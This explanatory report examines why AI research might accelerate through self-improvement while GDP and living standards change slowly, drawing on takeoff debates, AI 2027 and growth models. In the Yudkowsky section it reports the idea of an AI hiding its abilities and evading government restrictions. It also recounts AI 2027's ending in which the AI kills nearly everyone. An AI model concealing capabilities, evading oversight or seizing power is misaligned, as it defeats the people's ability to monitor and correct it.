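# Fast AI progress in AI research, slow change in the wider economy

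## What it means for AI research to outpace the economy

Progress is lopsided when AI capability in research and other digital work rises much faster than economic output and living standards. This outcome would follow from two forecasts that people usually make separately. Companies that build AI systems expect those systems to take over more and more of the work of building their successors. Many economists expect output in rich countries to grow at close to its usual pace for at least another decade, however capable the systems become. Both could be right, in which case AI systems would become extraordinarily capable while there was little change in what most people earn, what they die of or how they heat their homes.

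AI research would outpace the economy if AI systems inside a company rapidly improved AI while life outside changed little. The systems might suggest changes to the training code, run experiments overnight, write up the results by morning, and every few months finish a successor that does the same job better. Meanwhile, a nurse who lives a mile from the data centre might work the same shifts on the same ward as three years earlier, with pay that has risen slightly faster than prices and electricity that comes mostly from power stations older than the company. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, imagines ten million digital researchers at work in a datacentre while "daily life continues to look basically the same as before". Both could happen at once because a company can rewrite its own software in an afternoon,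 while building a ward, training its staff and satisfying its inspectors takes much longer. People disagree about whether this would happen and, if so, how long it would last.

### AI that improves AI

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making better AI systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide it into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI R&D automation means AI systems doing this work. It ranges from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that carry out every stage.

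AI research can become automatable before anyone automates it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines AI R&D as automatable once AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A laboratory could reach that point and still keep its researchers, because of regulation or because it is slow to change.

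The phrase "recursive self-improvement" in Cunningham and colleagues' title causes a lot of confusion. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Other people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include a blacksmith's hammer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask a narrower question, which is whether AI progress keeps speeding up by itself.

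Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability. If a model that once took 1,000 chips a month to train now takes 500, efficiency has doubled. Suppose efficiency doubles every twelve months until AI assistants arrive, and every six months from then on. Progress has sped up once and then held steady, and to speed it up again the developer must add outside inputs, such as more researchers or more chips. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the doubling time keeps shrinking with no growth in outside inputs, say from twelve months to six, then four, then three, because each system is better than the last at finding the next improvement.

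"Intelligence explosion" is the popular name for very fast AI progress driven by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good used the phrase in 1965, and thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues use the term more strictly, to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Progress can accelerate forever without meeting this definition. If successive doublings of capability take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (the $n$th takes $12/n$), their total length $12(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots)$ grows without limit, so capability is still finite at every date. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take only $12/(1-0.75) = 48$ months.

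Few people take the infinity literally. At some point chips, electricity or good ideas run short, and each doubling takes longer again. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They argue that full automation of research need not produce one if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if a shortage of some other input slows the work.

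### Narrow and broad capabilities

Some of what AI learns to do helps AI research and not much else. Narrow capabilities help improve AI algorithms and other easily checked work, while broad capabilities raise output across the economy. Easily checked work suits AI systems because they learn well from many attempts with quick, clear scores. A computer can time a thousand versions of a program overnight and keep the fastest, but finding out whether a school has improved takes years, and people will disagree about the result.

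Cunningham and colleagues build a model on this distinction, in which only the narrow abilities feed back into research. They concede that the distinction is too sharp. Easily checked work includes a lot of coding and mathematics, some of which firms pay for, and skill at it may carry over to messier jobs.

AI research could outpace the wider economy in two ways. AI systems could remain poor at most ordinary work, or they could become good at it while diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to general use, is slow. Output figures would look much the same in both cases. In the second case, though, the economy could catch up as soon as firms reorganised around AI, because the ability would already exist.

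### How economists measure output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. The IMF's *Measuring GDP* gives the example of a baker, whose loaf adds to GDP if he bakes it for a customer but not if he bakes it for his family. "Real" GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so a baker who goes from 20 loaves an hour to 22 has raised it by 10%. Capital deepening means more machines, buildings and software per worker, as when the owner buys the same baker a second oven. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is output growth that more labour or capital does not explain, as when the shop bakes more bread with the same baker and ovens because somebody worked out a better order for the proving and baking.

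The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, gives the sum that ties these together for the United States:

$$\text{labour productivity growth} \approx \text{TFP growth} + w_K \times \text{growth of capital per hour} + w_L \times \text{growth of labour composition}$$

The weights $w_K$ and $w_L$ are the shares of capital and labour in the value of output, and labour composition stands for the skill and experience of the workforce. For example, output per hour might rise 2% in a year. If capital per hour grows 3% and has a weight of one third, capital deepening contributes one percentage point. If labour composition grows 0.3% and has a weight of two thirds, it contributes another 0.2 points. The remaining 0.8 points are TFP. Statisticians calculate TFP by subtraction, so it is a catch-all that includes inventions, better management and economies of scale.

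An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If 1% more hours in the bakery produces 0.6% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to hours is 0.6.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. It is high for butter and margarine, and near zero for ovens and flour, since extra ovens can't make up for missing flour. When the elasticity is below one, each input is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that even an infinite supply of some tasks then leaves total output finite, because it is limited by the scarcest task, which they call a weak link. For example, software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so an infinite amount of it would make the country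 about 2% richer, according to Charles Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

### Growth arithmetic

Growth rates mislead people because small annual differences compound. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas suggest first deciding how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, then working out the annual rate. Multiplying income by $m$ in $T$ years requires an annual growth rate of $m^{1/T} - 1$. Doubling income in fifteen years takes 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6%.

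| Annual growth | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |

The top row roughly matches average growth per person in the United States over the past 150 years. After a slow start, growth must be faster to reach the levels in the later rows. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year fifteen requires about 6.1% a year for the remaining ten years, and a tenfold rise requires nearly 25%.

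Any claim that the economy is changing slowly should therefore include a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year may seem slow to someone whose software doubles in efficiency every few months, but it would be one of the great booms in the history of rich countries.

### Capability, output and well-being

People discussing AI progress tend to conflate what AI can do, what the economy produces, and how well people live. Any of these can change without the others changing.

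AI can become more capable without adding much to economic output. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI, as saying that AI that does amazing things but that nobody uses has no economic impact. Even heavy use does not guarantee a proportional gain. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but as Jones remarks, its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

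Output can also rise without making anyone better off. Statisticians count $100 of concert tickets the same as $100 of litigation, an example from Kroese (2024), *GDP in the Future*. The IMF says that GDP does not measure a country's overall standard of living, since it leaves out factors like environmental damage, lost leisure and how income is shared. For this reason, the United Nations' Human Development Index adds life expectancy and schooling to income.

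People can live better while GDP hardly moves. A cheap pill that prevents a disease may even lower GDP, because patients stop paying for surgery. A free AI tutor adds little to measured output, however much pupils learn. Economists call the value that users get beyond what they pay consumer surplus, and national accounts leave most of it out. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on his blog Conversable Economist, the economist Timothy Taylor thinks that gains in health or clean energy from AI-based research could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth. Poverty, disease and climate are therefore separate questions from GDP, since a country could see real change in one of them even if its output grows much more slowly than its AI research advances.

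### Three rival expectations

Some people expect AI research to advance rapidly within years while the wider economy follows only after a decade or more. Moll and Imas are close to this position. They believe an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They think faster growth would require several conditions at once, including quick automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on the goods that machines make.

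Others expect broad automation, in which AI takes over ordinary work across most industries before it can fully take over research. The research group Epoch AI, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, argues that a researcher's job involves long projects, teamwork and often physical lab work, so a system that could do all of it could already do most other jobs. This argument is strongest for medical scientists and weaker for AI researchers, who work almost entirely on computers.

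A third camp expects AI research to speed up first and growth across the whole economy to surge soon afterwards. In the scenario 80,000 Hours describes, AI progress accelerates dramatically over three to twelve months. The company developing the AI then sets hundreds of millions of AI workers to making chips, robots and scientific discoveries, and later to automating everything else. These workers could step into existing jobs, so they would spread faster than earlier technologies did.

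For the first few years, this third story and that of Moll and Imas would look the same to the nurse. They differ in how long the gap lasts. Published scenarios often obscure this question by assuming that more powerful AI has a larger economic effect. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* ranges from a modest case, in which AI's effect is hard to see in macroeconomic data, to an extreme case, in which self-improving AI probably drives a transformed economy. Under lopsided progress, AI would be as powerful as in the extreme case, but its effect would be as hard to see in the data as in the modest case.

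### Kinds of evidence

Written scenarios describe a sequence of events in detail, which can reveal overlooked steps, but vivid detail does not make a scenario more likely. Growth models work out the consequences of assumptions about elasticities, several of which nobody has measured well. Surveys record what informed people believe, and wagers show which of them will risk money on those beliefs.

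Controlled tests, in which researchers set AI systems a task and grade the result, provide the most direct evidence on whether AI will automate research before ordinary work. Chan and colleagues caution that existing tests mostly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as choosing which idea to pursue. A high score may also lead to only a small gain in a real workplace.

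Company records are closer to actual practice. Chan and colleagues want laboratories to track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers there are, how computing power is allocated and what share of the research budget goes to machines rather than staff. But companies decide what to publish, and engineers who believe AI has doubled their output may be mistaken. National statistics cover the whole economy and are compiled independently of AI companies, but they arrive late and mix the effects of AI with those of interest rates, wars and harvests. They also count the construction of a data centre as output in the year it takes place, long before anyone knows whether the machines inside will be useful.

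## Written scenarios in which the economy lags

The idea that AI could become extremely powerful while output barely changes grew out of an argument about warning signs. In a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output now grows about 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. If Christiano is right, people who follow economic statistics will have warning of powerful AI before it arrives.

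### The dispute over doubling times

Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, where "takeoff" means the climb from AI that is merely useful to AI far more capable than people. The blogger Scott Alexander explains Christiano's reasoning in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano argues that whenever someone can build an impressive machine, someone could have built a slightly worse one earlier that would have been worth nearly as much. AI that can double output in a year should therefore arrive some years after AI that can raise it by half. Christiano concedes that nuclear weapons broke this pattern and gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

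Even a slow takeoff could leave the economy looking normal until quite late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prompted a worked example in which AI can replace people at any task and its output triples every year, while human output stays fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
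| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so Christiano's prediction holds. Yet year 1 looks ordinary, and growth rises from 7% to 100% in only three years. Lopsided progress is compatible with his view as long as it doesn't last long.

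Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, replied to Christiano in 2021 that he expected economic growth to stay on trend until an AI was strong enough to get around government restrictions, and that the AI would then kill everyone. Governments decide when driverless cars may use the roads, who may build houses and which medicines reach patients. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucratic, so designing vaccines faster would save very little time. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky was serious when he said that driverless cars might still not be on sale to ordinary people on the day AI ends the world.

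Yudkowsky also doubted that a slightly worse machine would be worth nearly as much as the better one. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but not a tenth of our industry. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas AI companies work hard to make their products useful and would not overlook an easy tenfold improvement. Yudkowsky had another reason to distrust output figures, which was that an AI that meant harm might hide its abilities until it could act on them. Economists would meanwhile see disappointing results from the technology.

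Much of this disagreement depends on how long useful AI takes to spread through the economy compared with how long developers take to get from useful AI to overwhelming AI. If the first takes ten years and the second takes two, economic output will hardly change before overwhelming AI exists. Regulation slows the spread of AI more in some industries than in others, since a software firm needs no permit to use a coding assistant. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for cars, houses and medicines than for office work.

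### Decisive events before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, made a more general case in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that the event that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. One set of AI abilities would bring that about after some delay, and another set would speed up economic growth after its own delay. Nobody has shown that the two sets of abilities, or the two delays, are alike, so there is no reason to expect the two events to happen at the same time.

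He then suggested several ways the decisive event could come first. The skills needed to win at politics or war might be easier to develop than the skills needed to run an economy. New abilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser, but replacing millions of workers requires AI that is cheaper than they are. Faster growth requires new products, robots and factories, which take years to design, test and build, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might hoard the best AI, so that technology capable of speeding up growth never reached the market.

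AI research could also advance faster than firms can deploy its results. By the time firms had installed the tools that raise growth above 3% a year, laboratories might have invented several better generations, one of them dangerous. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, robots and driverless cars developed a few years earlier are still spreading when much stronger AI arrives, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%.

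His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Someone who watched world output for signs of upheaval would have missed most of the conquest.

Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this example, since other people could pick other precedents and this one has no clear equivalent of an AI that turns on its makers. Readers also questioned the dates. One exchange in the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* was about whether growth in 1700 was already high compared with earlier centuries. Kokotajlo answered that he had chosen 1700 because growth first began to look unusual then, and that the conquest was already irreversible by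 that time. Disease weakens the comparison too, because it killed a large part of the population of the Americas and made conquest much easier than European technology alone would have. The gap between conquest and growth also lasted centuries, and it is hard to know how to scale that down to AI.

In separate notes for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo tested Christiano's doubling rule against history. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before. The rule still technically held, because output had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so the later doubling looks partly like a recovery.

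Kokotajlo gives good reasons to think that AI could change who holds power before it changes output, though he allows that the reverse could happen. His argument offers little support for a decade-long economic lag, because most of the delays he describes last a few years.

### Industries that AI may not move

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado gave reasons for a much longer delay, asking, "What if AI changes everything except the economy?" He began with computers, which transformed office life. Yet American productivity has grown slowly since they arrived, except between 1995 and 2005. To find out whether AI would be different, he looked for what was holding back each of the largest industries.

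Housing is expensive in big cities mainly because of land-use rules, which local politics decides. Even after the internet, estate agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most American homes. Energy companies know how to build solar farms and power lines, but they face years of permits and lawsuits. The United States had banned supersonic flight over land for fifty years, and the government opposed cutting the crew of a freight train by even one person. The cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, which Dourado attributed mostly to dysfunction in the industry. He saw real openings for AI in battery chemistry, turbine design and above all drugs, since a pill that replaces an operation saves a lot of skilled labour. But these advances would still need the same permits and trials.

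Media was the only industry he was sure AI would disrupt, since it needs no permits, and it makes up perhaps 2% of world output. He expected people to gain little even there. He had two television channels as a child in Portugal and now has perhaps a million times as much to watch, and he was not sure another millionfold increase would change his life at all.

Dourado and Yudkowsky describe the same obstacle but disagree about whether AI could overcome it. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently strong AI to get round the regulators. Dourado thought stagnation would continue however good the models became, unless people did the political work of changing the rules. His evidence comes from computers, which needed a person to operate them, so it may not apply to AI that can do a whole job. Such AI could prepare a permit application or handle the paperwork for a clinical trial without any change in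 the law, but it could not vote at a planning meeting or make a disease progress faster so that a trial ends sooner.

His method also does not account for small industries becoming large ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* accepted that the industries Dourado examines might stagnate, but argued that chip-making could become the main driver of faster growth by about 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, or by about 2030 if it doubled every year. Either rate would be hard to sustain. Growth of 30% a year from 2023 to 2040 would make the industry about 86 times larger, and it would need power stations and factories that face the delays Dourado describes.

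### *AI 2027*, stage by stage

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is by far the most detailed of these scenarios. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. OpenBrain builds AI that is good at many things but best at AI research, because its leaders want to outpace China and their American rivals.

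AI 2027 measures the speed of AI research with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The figure includes the time experiments take. It is relative to the speed of human researchers, who would also run into diminishing returns. At a multiplier of 100, AI systems would use up five to ten years' worth of remaining discoveries in 18 to 37 days and then slow down.

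| Date in the story | Research multiplier | Government and military | Ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 early in the year | The Defense Department buys more AI, slowly | Junior programmers struggle; shares rise 30% |
| January–March 2027 | 3, then 4 | Officials prize AI for cyberwarfare; China steals a model | The best models stay inside OpenBrain |
| June–July 2027 | 10 | OpenBrain staff need security clearances | A cheap AI remote worker goes on sale |
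| August–September 2027 | 25, then 50 | The Pentagon plans for strikes on Chinese data centres | Job training, unemployment insurance and a stock market boom |
| 2028, if the race continues | AI is superintelligent | AI directs an arms build-up | Robot factories spread; people lose their jobs |

Algorithmic progress speeds up much less than the coding workforce grows. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI called Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because experiments still need chips and each extra coder adds less than the last. In June algorithmic progress is ten times as fast, but overall AI progress is only about five times as fast. This is because half of overall progress normally comes from adding computing power, and the supply of chips is growing at its usual rate.

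Life outside OpenBrain changes less than life inside it, partly because the company keeps its best models to itself. It holds back its January model so that it can concentrate on research. In July it releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than the model it uses internally but better than the company's typical employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers. Small teams make polished video games in a month, and one American in ten considers an AI a close friend. These are large changes to office jobs and to what people do on screens, but the story up to October 2027 includes no new hospitals or cheaper houses.

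In *AI 2027*, the gap between AI research and the wider economy closes in 2028. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, the company releases a superintelligent AI to the public, and the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where they waive most regulations. Human workers build the first factories under AI direction, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. New medicines arrive every week. By late 2029 most diseases can be cured and poverty has ended, but in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, people slow AI development, keep control and become rich. Alexander, one of the scenario's five authors, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that most of the economy is automated by about 2029.

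In *AI 2027*, AI research outpaces the wider economy for less than two years, from the superhuman coder of March 2027 to the robot factories of late 2028. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates possible obstacles to AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, from possible obstacles to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on both kinds being overcome quickly. Epoch AI, which expects broad automation to come first, would dispute that the obstacles to research will be overcome quickly.

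The half of the scenario about factories is at least as doubtful. Kokotajlo and colleagues observe that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and infer that a fully robotic economy might copy itself about as quickly. But a car is much simpler than a car factory, which contains machine tools, chips and furnaces from hundreds of other factories. The scenario also has governments scrap planning rules because they fear losing an arms race. War has had that effect before, as when the United States converted car plants to make aircraft in the 1940s. If politicians kept the rules, however, the same AI research would produce something closer to Dourado's scenario, at least for a while.

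### Changed dates and the real 2026

When they published, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030. Their forecasts moved later during 2025.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment from early 2026, found that progress on measures such as computing power, benchmark scores and revenue was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

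The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought the dates closer again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was close.

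By August the authors thought events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced a new extrapolation based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He estimated that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

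The forecasts depend on the starting uplift, and lowering it from 2 to 1.2 would delay the automated coder by about a year. Kokotajlo cites a study by the evaluation group METR that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated it at about 4. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

So far, 2026 has resembled the story more in the laboratories than in world politics. The authors judged their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. They found the mid-year section, "China Wakes Up", less accurate, because they saw no sign that Beijing had merged its AI companies into one national project. The best Chinese models did trail by several months, as predicted. The story exaggerated OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals, since the top companies were within about two months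 of each other at the end of 2025. The authors' largest error was about public attention, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

These scores lend some support to the first half of the forecast, in which AI takes over coding and then research. They provide very little evidence about whether the economy would follow within two years, because the dates for that part of the forecast have not arrived. Accurate predictions about chips and benchmarks in 2026 would not guarantee that a scenario is right about factories in 2028.

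In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. He said it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first, but "instead they're automating their own jobs first". His team's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what they think would happen if the order changed. The United States and China agree to ban fast, AI-driven research and spread existing AI widely, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Output nevertheless grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. In Kokotajlo's view, then, the economy lags mainly because research moves so fast, and it would boom if research paused, while Dourado would expect it to stay slow either way.

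### Separating capability from adoption

Writing a scenario month by month forces the writers to say who builds the factories and who waives the rules, so critics can check whether the sequence is coherent. A coherent scenario can still be improbable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has an 11% chance of happening. Its outcome may be more likely than that, because other sequences of events can lead to it. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything in about a year, but they thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which is anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

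Governments and international bodies have tended to write sets of scenarios. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* and a scenario note that the IMF issued in 2026 treat AI capability and AI adoption as separate variables. The scenarios can therefore include a future in which AI is extremely capable but most firms have barely changed, a stage that lasts only months in *AI 2027*. They can also include one in which fairly ordinary AI spreads everywhere and raises output more than a brilliant system that few people use. Separating the variables doesn't make any combination more likely, but it means that a forecast about AI research doesn't determine the forecast about the economy.

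A slow economy can eventually hold back AI research too. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes a path on which this happens. Firms adopt AI slowly because every use needs customisation, security checks and staff training. The promised economic transformation fails to appear, and private investors lose patience and stop funding giant new training facilities. For lopsided progress to last a decade, somebody would have to keep paying for the chips. Revenue from software customers might be enough, investors might keep faith in a later boom, or governments might pay for military reasons, as they do in *AI 2027*.

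## Models of AI improving AI

Forecasters use the term "software-only intelligence explosion" for a scenario in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress on the chips that companies already own. This would be an extreme case of lopsided progress, because a company could go through it without opening a new data centre.

Economists study this possibility with theories they first built for inventions in general. Cunningham and colleagues start with the simplest of these and add one piece at a time to show which one an explosion depends on.

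### Ideas that get harder to find

The starting point is a 1995 model by Charles Jones, which has human researchers and no AI. Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $\dot A$ is how much it improves per year. The improvement depends on how many researchers there are and how much they have already discovered. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools but also use up the easy ideas.

The elasticity $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ captures the balance between these effects. It is the percentage by which the yearly improvement changes when efficiency is 1% higher and the number of researchers stays the same. If it is 0.4, then once efficiency has doubled, the same team adds about 1.3 times as much efficiency per year as before. But efficiency is now twice as high, so its growth rate falls by a third. With a fixed team, growth speeds up only if the elasticity is above one. Economists who have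 studied industries from farming to semiconductors find values well below one, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

AI seems to follow the same pattern. Matching GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, now takes about a 700th of the training it took then. But the leading laboratories have been doubling or tripling their staff every year.

### The loop through capability

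Now let AI help with the research. Write $C$ for AI capability. More efficient algorithms raise $C$ even if the company buys no chips, because the same computing power trains a better model. The better model then speeds up the search for algorithms. To find the strength of this loop, multiply the elasticities along it, then add the direct effect of past discoveries. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is greater than one:

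$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

In this example, the direct effect is still 0.4, 1% more efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and 1% more capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.35%. The loop then contributes $0.35 \times 2 = 0.7$, for a total of 1.1, and the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 7% each time efficiency doubles. If 1% more capability raised the improvement by only 0.25%, AI would still be doing a lot of useful research, but the total would be 0.9 and the growth rate would fall by about 7% with each doubling.

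The elasticities can also change, so an acceleration may be temporary, and a few months of faster progress would be weak evidence of an explosion. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same amount, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the company would only halve its costs, and further progress would have to come from the other process. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that runs a chip at half its maximum speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with inventing new model designs.

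### Why research can accelerate while output does not

The loop needs only narrow capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues write these as $C_1$ and broad capabilities as $C_2$. Research accelerates by itself if the sum above exceeds one when $C_1$ replaces $C$, regardless of $C_2$.

Whether ordinary work benefits depends on how much each efficiency gain improves AI's broad capability, and on whether later gains improve it as much. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency at first makes AI 1% better at ordinary work. Later, the remaining jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has recorded, such as how a plumber tracks down a leak, and the same gain makes AI only 0.5% better at them. Even if efficiency is then growing 1.5 times as fast, AI is improving at ordinary work more slowly than before.

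The extra term, which the economists call a superelasticity, measures this change. It is the percentage by which the pass-through changes when efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capability accelerates only if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1$$

When the first two terms add up to 1.1 and an extra term is −0.3, the total is 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency then makes algorithms improve about 7% faster and broad capability improve about 13% more slowly. If output tracks broad capability, economic growth does not accelerate even though AI research speeds up.

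The pass-through may well fall, because much ordinary work is hard to check. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of biology, where feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive than it is for training code. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues also think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

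But nobody has measured the extra term for ordinary work. The nearest evidence is that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, have risen by a roughly constant amount each time training compute doubled. That suggests a steady effect on benchmark scores, but those scores may be a poor guide to ordinary work such as plumbing. The gap could also close suddenly. An AI trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

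### The 15% threshold

To find out how strong the loop is today, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers:

$$\text{return to research} \times e \times \text{response of capability to efficiency} > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One widely used estimate is that efficiency triples every year. Research staff and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

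For capability they use the Epoch index. A regression of index scores on training compute gives a response of about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The unknown is $e$, the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point. Filling in the other two numbers gives

$$1 \times e \times 6.5 > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e > 0.15$$

For each doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last, one more point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. A doubling adds 4.5 points, which at that rate would roughly double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

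The economists estimate how much each point has sped up work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold speed-up in their own work. Over 16 points, that is $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, or 9% per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to reach the threshold. Reaching it over the same 16 points would have required a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

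Several of these inputs are weak. The fourfold figure comes from asking staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes how much faster people do their tasks, and labour is only one part of research. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from less than a doubling each year to a tenfold gain, and the choice can reverse the conclusion:

| Assumption | Needed per index point | Estimated per index point |
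|---|---|---|
| The economists' own figures | 15% | 9% |
| Staff speed-up is twofold | 15% | 4% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |

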